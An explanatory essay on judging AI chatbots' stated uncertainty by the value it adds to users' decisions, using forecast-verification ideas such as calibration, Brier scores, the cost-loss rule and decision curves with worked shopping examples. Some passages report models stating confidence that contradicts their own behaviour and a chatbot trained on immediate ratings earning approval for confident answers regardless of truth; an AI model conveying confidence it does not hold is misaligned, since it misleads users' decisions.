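# Judging AI uncertainty communication by decision value rather than user preference

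## What it means for stated uncertainty to be good

Uncertainty communication is the part of an AI system's answer that indicates how likely the rest of the answer is to be right. It can be a percentage, a hedge such as "probably", or a refusal to answer. One way to evaluate it is to ask people how much they like the answers. Weather forecasters developed another, which is to measure how much better people's decisions are with the stated uncertainty than without it. The two methods can favour different systems, so an evaluator has to know what each one measures.

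A shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a store's chatbot whether a certain model has it. The chatbot relies on a product table that doesn't list this model's resolution. It could answer "yes", "probably", "70% likely" or "the listing does not give the resolution". The shopper can buy the set, check the manufacturer's page first, or leave. Checking takes ten minutes, which she wastes if the answer was right, but if she buys without checking and the answer was wrong, she has to return the television. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an experiment around purchases of this kind, in which the chatbot could see each product's features and the buyer could not. The confidence the answer conveys matters to such a buyer because she has little else to go on when deciding whether to check.

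### The forms stated uncertainty takes

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, uses the term "verbalized uncertainty" for confidence expressed in language. Numerical confidence is the easiest kind to evaluate. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses one prompt to request a one-sentence answer followed by a confidence score between 0 and 100, and another to request hedging in words when the model is unsure.

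*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses short stories that may or may not contain enough evidence to settle a yes/no question, and there the only difference between certainty and doubt can be "is" or "might". The paper also counts "I don't know" as an expression of uncertainty. That answer tells the user that the system is unsure but leaves out its best guess, which might have been useful. In a longer answer, the user also needs to know which claim is uncertain. If a paragraph makes ten claims and one date is doubtful, marking that date is more helpful than giving a percentage for the whole paragraph, which doesn't show the user where the doubt is.

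An evaluator cannot assume that these forms carry the same information. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected confidence from five models in the open-weight Qwen2.5 family in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass, where a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. If all three formats reflected the same underlying confidence, they should have ranked the questions in much the same order. On a scale where 1 means identical order, the rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.25, 0.13 and −0.07.

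Of the 15,000 stated numbers, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Yet in 26.8% of those cases, the model passed on the question when points were at stake. Under that scoring, passing is the better choice only if the chance of being right is below two thirds, so it contradicts a stated 90. These models are small, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the size of the discrepancy may differ in leading systems. High stated numbers are an old pattern, though. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

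### Consistency, quality and value

Meteorologists had to decide what makes a forecast good long before the question arose for chatbots, and they still use Allan Murphy's answer. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) observed that forecasters and users often disagree about which forecasts are good because they are unclear about what goodness is. He distinguished three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the agreement between forecasts and what then happened. Value is the extra benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecast.

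A flood in North Dakota illustrates a failure of consistency. In April 1997 the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, where the levees could hold 52. Past errors in the service's flood forecasts implied about a 35% chance that the water would top the levees. The service emphasised the 49-foot prediction and did not tell the public about the uncertainty. Its forecasters later told researchers that they had feared losing public confidence. The river crested at 54 feet. The statistician Nate Silver, who told this story in a magazine article excerpted in *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012), notes that the city could have reinforced its flood walls with sandbags. Four years before the flood, Murphy had called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" and warned that it generally does the greatest possible damage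 to quality and value as well (quoted in Brown, 2002, *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*).

Outsiders can rarely check consistency. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, examined 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City but could not assess it because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements. A language model is somewhat more open to inspection. Researchers can ask it the same question many times and see whether the answers agree, or train a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Ghosh and colleagues did both. The two signals agreed moderately in most of their tests, but the models' stated confidence was nearly unrelated to either (a pooled correlation of 0.086). This is the AI counterpart of Grand Forks, although neither signal is a belief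 in the full sense. The probe was trained to predict whether repeated answers would agree, and a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

An evaluator needs only the forecasts and the outcomes to measure quality. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim compared 14 months of the US channel's rain forecasts with rainfall at 42 locations. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. An evaluator can test a chatbot the same way, by collecting the answers it gave a 20% chance of being right and calculating what percentage were right.

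Forecasts acquire value by influencing what users do. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes Murphy's line that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value". The same forecast can be worth a great deal to a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella and nothing to a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city, or the reverse. Wilson, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, concludes that an evaluator must therefore normally recalculate value for each user, with information about how sensitive that user is to the weather.

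In the television case, the relevant information is the shopper's requirement and the prices. Liang and colleagues gave a shopper 0 for choosing nothing, −1 for choosing a set that lacked the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid. To measure the value of stated uncertainty, an evaluator still has to subtract from these scores what the same shoppers would have scored without it.

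### Measuring quality on ten answers

Most published evaluations of stated confidence measure its quality, and they share a few terms. In the invented example below, systems A and B give the same answers to ten questions, get six right, and differ only in their stated confidence.

| Answer | Outcome | Confidence, system A | Confidence, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 90% |
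| 3 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 50% |
| 7 | wrong | 60% | 50% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 50% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 50% |
| **Expected calibration error** | | **0** | **0.20** |
| **Brier score** | | **0.24** | **0.13** |

*Calibration* means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. System A is perfectly calibrated because six of the ten answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. System B is miscalibrated because all of its 90% answers are right but only one in five of its 50% answers is.

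*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures this. The evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. System B has a gap of 0.10 on half its answers and 0.30 on the other half, so its ECE is 0.20. ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. In one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the same probe had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen groups and 0.034 with ten.

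*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. System A has no discrimination, while System B's average confidence is 83% on right answers and 50% on wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This is 0.92 for B and 0.5 for A, the same as a coin toss.

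The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. System A loses 0.16 on each right answer and 0.36 on each wrong one, for a mean of 0.24. System B loses 0.01 on each of its 90% answers and 0.25 on each of the others, for a mean of 0.13. Meteorologists split the score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

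Reliability here is the calibration error, calculated with squared gaps. Resolution is closely related to discrimination and measures how far the success rates of the different confidence groups are from the overall success rate. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and answers, and is 0.24 for both systems. A's score is therefore 0 − 0 + 0.24, and B's is 0.05 − 0.16 + 0.24.

A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true belief. Wilson describes the strict version as one under which forecasters cannot improve their score by any policy of departing from their judgement. The Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, qualifies. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes 70% expects 0.21 from stating 70%, 0.25 from stating 90%, and 0.30 from stating 100%. Without the squaring, the rule rewards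 exaggeration, because the expected absolute difference is 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a false 100%. ECE does not protect against misstated beliefs either. If a system rightly believes that half its answers are certain to be correct and the others have a 20% chance, it can state those beliefs or state 60% for every answer, and both policies bring its ECE to zero over many answers.

### How the three come apart

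Suppose a user of these two systems checks every answer whose stated confidence is below 80%. With system A she checks all ten, as she would if she knew only that the system is right six times in ten. With system B she checks five and finds all four mistakes. System B saves her five checks even though its ECE is worse. A more cautious user, who checks everything below 95%, would check all ten answers with either system.

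B's fault is also easier to repair. If an evaluator replaced B's 90% with 100% and its 50% with 20%, B's ECE on these answers would fall to zero and its Brier score to 0.08. In practice, the evaluator would have to choose the new percentages using different answers from the ones used to test them. Relabelling can't help A, because A gives right and wrong answers the same number.

Real systems show the same pattern. Ghosh and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten repeated answers, using 842 questions with both measures. The stated confidence, once calibrated, had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070), so an evaluator who looked at ECE alone would have picked it. But it was the less informative signal, with only half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The models were right on 28% of these questions, and a system that stated 28% every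 time would have had a Brier score of about 0.202. The calibrated confidence stayed close to that flat forecast, never rising above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task.

In weather forecasting, a forecast's quality can differ from its value. *Forecast verification*, a reference website for meteorologists, gives clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of a forecast with high quality and little value. The same is true of a chatbot's statement that it is 99% sure Paris is the capital of France. The website also describes a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Its forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it could be very useful to a forecaster who has to warn the region. In another paper, Murphy compared probability forecasts with yes/no forecasts and with the long-run average. He found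 that even moderately miscalibrated probabilities were more valuable to most users, and perhaps all.

Quality is still relevant to value, but Murphy argues in the 1993 essay that the relation is nonlinear, and that value may not rise with quality unless the evaluator treats quality as having several aspects. In *Extreme Weather Bench*, McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about AI weather models, which researchers mostly compare by average error across the globe. The daily minimum temperature matters a great deal in a heat wave, because people who cannot cool down at night are more likely to die, but a global average hides errors in forecasting that minimum.

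A forecast should state how likely an event is and leave the user to weigh the stakes. *Forecast verification* accepts that deliberate overforecasting may be justified for a rare and costly event such as fog at an airport, but everyone else who reads the forecast then gets a probability adjusted to the airport's stakes. Wilks argues that the probabilistic format is essential for keeping the forecaster's role separate from the decision maker's. The forecaster supplies the probability, and the decision maker, who knows what each mistake would cost, sets the threshold for acting (the cost-loss model makes this exact). A chatbot that hedges every medical answer heavily because medical mistakes are serious makes the same kind of adjustment, and its users cannot tell whether a hedge means that the answer is doubtful or only that the subject is serious.

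### What a preference rating records

A preference rating is a user's or annotator's judgement of an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a helpfulness score or a choice between two answers. It does not directly measure consistency, because the rater sees only what the system stated, not the signals inside it. It does not measure quality unless the rater knows the right answer, and users seldom ask questions they can already answer. Value is even harder to measure this way, because it depends on what the user would have done without the stated uncertainty, which nobody observes from a single conversation.

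The timing of the rating matters. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, participants decided whether to buy a product and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Liang and colleagues treat the first rating as based on the buyer's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, which the chatbot's answer has just influenced. A confident "yes, it has 8K" can therefore earn a high rating before the buyer finds out whether it is true. When the chatbot had been trained on such immediate ratings, the immediate ratings it received did not correlate significantly with how well the purchases served the buyers.

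A rating taken after the outcome comes closer to measuring decision value, but it still measures the user's satisfaction. A buyer who paid twice the price of the cheapest suitable television scores 0.5 on the study's measure of utility but may be entirely content. Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so they could not know whether they had passed up a good television.

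Ratings give evaluators information they need. They can show that a hedge was confusing or that people found a row of percentages tiresome, and a forecast that nobody uses has very low value, as McGovern and colleagues point out. Problems start when approval replaces the other measures, and commercial weather forecasting was an early example. In the article that Curry excerpted, Silver attributes the Weather Channel's inflated rain chances to its viewers, who forgive a forecast of rain on a day that turns out fine but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told him that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". Marginal Revolution's *What's the chance of rain?* (2012) also quotes Silver's book as saying that commercial forecasters round a 50% chance of rain to 40% or 60% because 50% looks indecisive.

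Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, suggest that the bias could instead be a by-product of the forecasting tools. The channel's forecasters did not edit the probabilities directly. They changed the worded forecast, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the number. Bickel and Kim did find that forecasts more than six days ahead avoided 50%, but human forecasters rarely touched those, and the same-day forecasts gave a 50% chance of rain more often than either 40% or 60%. The forecasts were poorly calibrated under either explanation, but comparing them with rainfall cannot show whether the forecasters also stated something they did not believe, which is a question about consistency.

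### The question for an evaluator

The question "Is this system's stated uncertainty good?" is therefore incomplete when "good" means valuable. Lazo, in *Economics of weather impacts and weather forecasts*, asks anyone who puts a value on weather information to specify who receives the value and what the comparison is. The same details change the result for the television. A shopper who can return the set free of charge may do well to buy on a 60% answer, while one who is ordering from abroad may need 95%. The comparison could be a chatbot that answers a flat "yes", a chatbot that attaches its average accuracy to every answer, or a shopper who ignores the chatbot and reads the manufacturer's page each time. A system could look valuable compared with the first and worthless compared with the last. Before choosing a score or recruiting participants, an evaluator has to specify who the stated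 uncertainty is supposed to help, in which decision, and compared with what alternative.

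## Writing down the decision and computing what the uncertainty is worth

Once an evaluator knows whose decision is at stake, calculating what stated uncertainty is worth to that person is mostly arithmetic. The evaluator lists the user's possible actions and the possible outcomes, and assigns a loss to each combination. These losses determine how doubtful an answer must be before the user should act differently. The evaluator then adds up users' losses when they act on the stated uncertainty, their losses without it, and their losses if they knew exactly which answers were wrong. *Relative economic value* is the reduction in loss from the stated uncertainty as a share of the reduction from perfect knowledge.

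### The costs and the threshold

In the earlier television example, the chatbot has told the shopper that a set has 8K resolution. If we measure losses in units of ten minutes of her time, reading the manufacturer's page is a loss of 1, and buying a set that lacks 8K and returning it is a loss of 10.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check before buying | 1 | 1 |
| Buy without checking | 0 | 10 |

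The table assumes that a check always exposes a wrong answer and that she loses nothing more once she knows. Call the cost of checking C, the loss from an uncaught error L, and the probability that the answer is wrong p. Checking costs C whatever the truth is. Buying without checking costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it costs pL on average. Checking is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, which gives the cost-loss rule:

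check when p > C/L

The ratio C/L is her decision threshold. Here it is 0.1, so she should check any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, meaning a stated confidence below 90%. If the only way to check were a half-hour phone call, C would be 3 and the threshold would be 0.3, so she should check only answers with a stated confidence below 70%.

Few real decisions have such a tidy table. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the threshold for any four costs. For the shopper it comes to this:

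threshold = cost of a needless check ÷ (cost of a needless check + saving from a needed check)

Suppose the manufacturer's page is so vague that it exposes only six in ten wrong answers. Checking a wrong answer now means losing 1 plus a 40% chance of losing another 10, or 5 on average. Checking therefore saves 5 instead of 9, which raises the threshold from 1/10 to 1/6. An evaluator who overlooked this would have shoppers check too often. *Decision curve analysis revisited* reaches the same formula from medicine, by weighing the loss from treating a healthy person against the profit from treating a sick one. When the user has more than two actions, such as leaving the shop, the evaluator works out the average loss from each action at each confidence level and picks the action with the smallest average loss.

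Richardson traces the model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. In 1955 Thompson and Brier showed that a user who faces the same choice many times does best in the long run by protecting whenever the probability exceeds C/L. Murphy used the model in 1977 to compare users' costs under several kinds of forecast, including a perfect one. Richardson then plotted the value of European forecasts for users with every possible C/L. Developers still use the method for AI weather models, including *GenCast* (2023) and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which predicts extreme rain up to six hours ahead.

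### The three totals

Let o be the share of answers that are wrong. A user who knows only this share has two sensible policies. She can check everything, at a cost of C per answer, or check nothing, at an average cost of oL. She takes whichever is cheaper, and that is the cost without stated uncertainty. If she knew exactly which answers were wrong, she would check only those, at an average cost of oC. The cost with stated uncertainty is what she pays when she applies the threshold to each stated confidence. Then:

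relative economic value = (cost without − cost with) ÷ (cost without − cost with perfect knowledge)

A value of 1 means the stated uncertainty is as useful as perfect knowledge. At 0, the user would do equally well knowing only the system's overall accuracy. Below 0, she would do better to ignore the system's stated confidence.

### Three systems with the same accuracy

Systems A, B and C are an invented example, unrelated to the pair in the ten-answer table. Each tells 100 shoppers that a set has 8K and is wrong 20 times.

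| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.5% | 80 | 10 |
| A | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| B | 100% | 25 | 0 |
| B | 73.3% | 75 | 20 |
| C | none, a flat "yes" | 100 | 20 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, so both have an expected calibration error of zero. A has the better Brier score, at 0.1375 against 0.1467 for B.

Shoppers who can check an answer for 1 should check any answer below 90%. All of A's answers are below 90%, so A's users check all 100 and pay 100. B's users skip the 25 answers at 100% and pay 75 to check the rest. Shoppers who knew only that one answer in five is wrong would check everything for 100, because checking nothing would cost them 200. Knowing exactly which answers are wrong would reduce the cost to 20. A's relative value is therefore (100 − 100) ÷ (100 − 20), or 0, and B's is (100 − 75) ÷ (100 − 20), or 0.31.

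Now suppose checking an answer costs 3, so shoppers should check only answers that are less than 70% likely to be right. A's users trust the 80 answers at 87.5% and lose 100 on the ten errors among them. Checking the other 20 answers costs 60, for a total of 160. B's users trust everything, because even 73.3% is above the threshold, and lose 200. Without stated confidence, checking everything would cost 300 and checking nothing would cost 200, so the comparison figure is 200. Users who knew which answers were wrong would check only those, at a total cost of 60. A's relative value is therefore 40 ÷ 140, or 0.29, and B's is 0.

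| | Cost when checking costs 1 | Relative value | Cost when checking costs 3 | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Perfect knowledge | 20 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| System A | 100 | 0 | 160 | 0.29 |
| System B | 75 | 0.31 | 200 | 0 |
| System C | 200 | −1.25 | 200 | 0 |

Stated confidence helps a shopper only if it changes what she does. When checking takes little time, she would check every answer by default. She would skip the check at B's 100%, but not at either of A's two numbers. When checking takes a long time, she would trust every answer by default. A's 50% would lead her to check, but B's 73.3% would not. An evaluator who chose by Brier score would give the ten-minute checkers the system that doesn't help them.

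System C never hedges, and its users never check. When checking costs 1, they lose 200, which is 100 more than shoppers who know only the system's overall accuracy. Perfect knowledge would have saved those shoppers 80, so C's value is −100/80, or −1.25. When checking costs 3, trusting every answer is the right policy for anyone who cannot tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, so C's flat "yes" does no harm. The calculation assumes that C's users trust its flat answers and that A's and B's users follow the cost-loss rule, and only an experiment with people can confirm these assumptions.

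The baseline shopper in this example knows that the chatbot is right 80% of the time, but a newcomer may not know that and may trust every answer. If the baseline were such a newcomer, the values at the lower checking cost would be 0.56 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. Evaluators should therefore report which baseline they used.

Relative value measures what the stated uncertainty contributes, so an evaluator choosing between whole systems should compare total costs as well. Chatbots can differ in how many mistakes they make, whereas weather forecasters predicting rain in the same city all face the same number of rainy days. Suppose a fourth system is wrong only five times in 100 and gives no indication of its confidence. Its relative value is 0 at either checking cost, yet the total cost for users who trust it completely is 50, which is lower than the total for users of A or B at either checking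 cost.

The example also treats the counts as exact long-run rates. In a real test, 25 answers without an error would not prove that B's 100% label is safe. The ten-minute checker should start checking at an error rate of 10%, and if that were the label's true error rate, a sample of 25 would still contain no errors about 7% of the time. The evaluator needs enough answers in each confidence group to tell whether the group's error rate is above or below the threshold.

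### How accuracy can rise while value falls

Murphy warned that a forecast's value may not rise with its quality, and he examined the problem with Ehrendorfer in a 1987 paper. Doswell and Brooks illustrate this with an extreme case in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*. A forecast service that is always wrong would still be very valuable to a sensible user, because she could prepare for the opposite of whatever it predicts.

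Their more realistic case uses the probability of detection, the share of events that a forecaster predicted. A forecaster can raise it by predicting the event more often, but users who suffer from false alarms may then be worse off. The same can happen with a chatbot that marks doubtful answers. Suppose 20 of the chatbot's answers are wrong. An old version marks 20 answers, including 10 of the wrong ones, and a new version marks 60, including 15 of the wrong ones, so the share of errors caught rises from 50% to 75%. Suppose also that checking an answer costs 3 and each missed error costs 10. Users who check every marked answer have a total cost of 160 with the old version (60 for checks and 100 for missed errors) and 230 with the new one (180 for checks and 50 for missed errors). With the new version, they would do better to ignore the marks and lose 200.

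Doswell and Brooks report that Murphy and Ehrendorfer concluded that no single measure can describe every aspect of accuracy, even for yes/no forecasts of a yes/no event. So no single measure, including the Brier score, suits every user. The Brier score in effect averages over users with all possible thresholds, but a shopper has only one. The difference between 73.3% and 100% helps her only if her threshold lies between them.

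Discrimination can mislead in another way. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every risk from a cancer model by ten. Patients at higher risk still get higher numbers than those at lower risk, so discrimination stays the same. But a man whose risk is 40% would hear that it is 4% and decline a biopsy he ought to have.

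Doswell and Brooks nevertheless think forecasts are unlikely to become more valuable to most users as they become less accurate, whichever reasonable measure of accuracy is used. The conflict arises when two systems have different strengths, as A and B do, or when a developer improves one measure in a way that worsens another.

### When one system is better for every user

Sometimes an evaluator can rank two systems without knowing how much each kind of error matters to their users. The statistician David Blackwell gave the condition for this in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He called one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a user of the first can match any result that the second makes possible. He linked this to *sufficiency*, which an evaluator can check. One source is sufficient for another if someone who sees only the first source's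 output could imitate the second, adding random noise where necessary.

A sufficient source must be at least as good because its user could always blur the information herself and act as she would have acted on the poorer source. Blackwell proved the converse for problems with two possible states, such as whether an answer is right or wrong. So if one system is at least as good for every user, blurring its output can produce the other system's output.

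A hypothetical system D has the same accuracy as A and B. It states 100% on 40 answers, all correct, 75% on 40 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and 50% on 20 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Relabeling D's 100% and 75% answers as 87.5% turns it into A. Keeping 25 randomly chosen 100% answers at 100% and relabeling all the others as 73.3% turns it into B. D is therefore at least as valuable as either system to every user who follows the cost-loss rule. Its relative value is 0.5 when checking costs 1, compared with 0.31 for B, and 0.29 when checking costs 3, the same as A's.

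No amount of blurring turns A into B or B into A. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, applied Blackwell's idea to forecasters and gave a test for comparing calibrated ones. For each chatbot, the test adds up how far each answer's stated confidence falls below a chosen level, counting answers above the level as zero. One system is sufficient for the other only if its total is at least as large at every level.

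At the 90% level, A has 80 answers that fall short by 2.5 points and 20 that fall short by 40, for a total of 1,000 points. B has 75 answers that fall short by 16.7 points, for a total of 1,250. At the 70% level, A's total is 400 and B's is 0. B has the higher total at the 90% level and A has the higher total at the 70% level, so neither is sufficient for the other. The totals correspond to money or time saved. In this example, dividing them by ten gives what a shopper with that threshold saves compared with never checking. The shopper saves 100 with A and 125 with B at the 90% level, and 40 with A and 0 with B at the 70% level.

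DeGroot and Fienberg emphasise that this ordering is only partial. The lowest-ranked calibrated forecaster always states the overall average, and the highest-ranked states only 0% or 100% and is always right. Between these extremes, many pairs of forecasters have no ranking that holds for everyone. An evaluator comparing two calibrated systems of equal accuracy should run the test first, because a system that passes it is the safe choice whatever the stakes. If neither passes, the evaluator needs information about the users to choose between the systems.

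### When the costs are hard to state

Few people can quantify the harm a mistake would do them, but the threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is compared with the other. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. That limit sets the threshold at 10% and implies that missing such a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

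Richardson recommends a similar method for outcomes that have no price. The evaluator asks the user to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble on the best and worst ones. For example, the evaluator could ask the shopper whether she would rather spend ten minutes checking or take a 5% chance of having to return the set, then repeat the question with a 15% chance. Her threshold is the probability at which she has no preference. This method also accounts for people who dislike risk, who Richardson thinks are probably the majority. They will take precautions at a lower probability than average losses alone would justify.

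Dislike of risk can move the threshold a long way. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, simulated a month of daily warnings for an event that occurs on one day in 30, with protection costing a tenth of the loss. The best false-alarm rate was 8% of the days without an event for a user who wanted the lowest average loss, and 23% for a user who wanted to limit the total loss in unusually bad months. An evaluator who uses only average costs would conclude that the second user acts on too many warnings.

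Sometimes the evaluator can measure the costs directly. Doswell and Brooks argue that asking users how valuable they find forecasts is not enough, and that what matters is what they would lose without them. They point to a 1995 study by Leigh, who worked with one airline at one airport on whether to load extra fuel in case bad weather forced a plane to land elsewhere. Extra fuel costs money to carry because it adds weight, and an unplanned diversion costs money too. According to Richardson, the ratios of cost to loss in this study ranged from 0.01 to 0.12. He also lists 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Protection cost little compared with the loss in all these cases, but that may not hold for a chatbot's users, some of whom have no easy way to check an answer.

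Vickers and colleagues answer the objection more bluntly: if nobody can say whether a 40% risk of cancer is high or low, the prediction cannot help anyone decide about a biopsy, and there is no reason to evaluate it as a decision aid. Similarly, if a chatbot's developer cannot name any decision in which a user should act differently at 60% than at 90%, the percentages seem to serve no purpose.

### When users have different thresholds

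Even if each user can state a threshold, a chatbot may have millions of users, and one figure cannot represent them. The usual answer is to calculate the value for a range of thresholds and show all the results. For the three systems, with an uncaught error still costing 10, they are:

| Cost of checking | Check below | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 0 | 0.31 | −3.75 |
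| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0.31 | −1.25 |
| 1.5 | 85% | 0.17 | 0.31 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 75% | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B is better when checking costs less than about 1.8, and A is better from there up to 5. A's value peaks when checking costs 2, where C/L equals the share of answers that are wrong. Richardson shows that the value of a yes/no forecast always peaks at this point. Checking everything and checking nothing cost the same there, so the user has no good default and the most to gain from information.

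Weather forecasts produce similar curves. Richardson found that a single yes/no forecast of rain five days ahead gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it. An ensemble, which runs many slightly different forecasts and uses the share that predict rain as the probability, was better for all users and helped a much wider range of them. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), an AI ensemble also helped a wider range of users. Its one-day-ahead forecasts of unusual warmth at weather stations had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71, compared with 0.06 to 0.56 for a single forecast.

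Medical researchers have their own version, *decision curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It plots *net benefit*, the number of cases found minus a penalty for each false alarm that depends on the threshold. Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical group of men with suspicious blood tests, 10% of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. A further test detects 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. For every 100 men, it leads to 13 biopsies, of which 4 find cancer and 9 are unnecessary.

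At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary biopsies count as much as one cancer found, so the test's net benefit is 4 − 9/9, or 3 cancers per 100 men. A biopsy for everyone finds all 10 cancers but leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies, so its net benefit is 10 − 90/9, or 0. At a threshold of 5%, 19 unnecessary biopsies count as much as one cancer found. The net benefit is then 3.5 for the test and 5.3 for a biopsy for everyone, so patients who are very worried about cancer should have the biopsy without the test.

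Net benefit and relative economic value rank equally accurate systems the same way at any given threshold. For the chatbots, the cases found are wrong answers that the user checks, and the false alarms are right answers that she checks. Multiplying the net benefit per answer by L − C gives the average saving compared with never checking. When checking costs 1, that saving is 1 unit per answer for chatbot A and 1.25 for chatbot B, as before. Net benefit is practical for users with extreme thresholds because it does not divide by the saving from perfect knowledge, which is tiny for them. That division is why chatbot C's relative economic value is as low as −3.75 in the top row of the table.

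The curves can show whether a model is worth using when quality measures leave this unclear. In an example from *Decision curve analysis*, Nam and colleagues compared two models of prostate cancer risk, one of which had better discrimination (0.67 against 0.61) but some miscalibration. A doctor can't tell from this which model to use, or whether to use either, but can find out by comparing net benefit at the thresholds doctors actually use.

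The evaluator has to choose the range of thresholds before looking at the results, because a range chosen afterwards could favour one system. Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% for prostate biopsies because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before agreeing to one. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tests thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, which are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% and below the level at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. For a chatbot, the evaluator could set the lower end from the users with the quickest checks and the most harmful errors, and the upper end from those with the slowest checks and the least harmful errors.

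If one system has the highest value across the whole range, the evaluator can recommend it without knowing each user's threshold. If the curves cross inside the range, as A's and B's do at a C/L of about 0.18, the evaluator has to specify which users each system suits. B suits a shop whose customers can look up a specification in a few minutes, while A suits one that sells refurbished sets with no published specifications, where checking means phoning a supplier.

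The evaluator also has to decide how the imagined user reads the percentages. *MW-Nowcast* tries every probability threshold for each type of user and reports the highest value. *Forecast verification* recommends the same procedure. This measures what the forecasts could be worth to someone who has learned how to read them, but the value can be very different for a new user who takes the numbers at face value. Suppose system B were overconfident and stated 95% instead of 73.3%. A shopper who checks below 90% would then never check, and the value for her would be −1.25, the same as C's. A search over thresholds would find the rule "check anything below 100%", which gives a value of 0.31. For a chatbot, the evaluator should calculate both figures, since most users will never see enough outcomes to work out the better rule. A large gap between the two suggests that the percentages need relabelling.

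## Turning words such as "probably" into a probability

The cost-loss rule compares a probability with a threshold, but chatbots mostly express doubt in words. If a chatbot tells the shopper that a television "probably" has 8K resolution, the evaluator must convert "probably" into a number to work out whether the shopper should check.

A phrase such as "probably" could be matched to three probabilities. The model's *internal confidence* is how sure the model is of the claim, which researchers estimate from repeated answers or from signals inside the model. The *conveyed confidence* is the probability that the wording suggests to a typical reader. The *reader's confidence* is the probability that a particular user takes from it. Consistency is agreement between internal and conveyed confidence. Decision value depends on the reader's confidence, because the user compares it with her threshold.

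### Fixed tables of phrases

The simplest method is a lookup table. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) uses one based on a survey in which people matched phrases to probabilities. The table gives "probably" a range of 63–74% and "likely" 75–86%. A language model separates each answer into a claim and one of 16 listed phrases. Each phrase counts as the midpoint of its range, 68.5% for "probably" and 80.5% for "likely", so the evaluator can calculate ECE and the Brier score as if the system had stated numbers.

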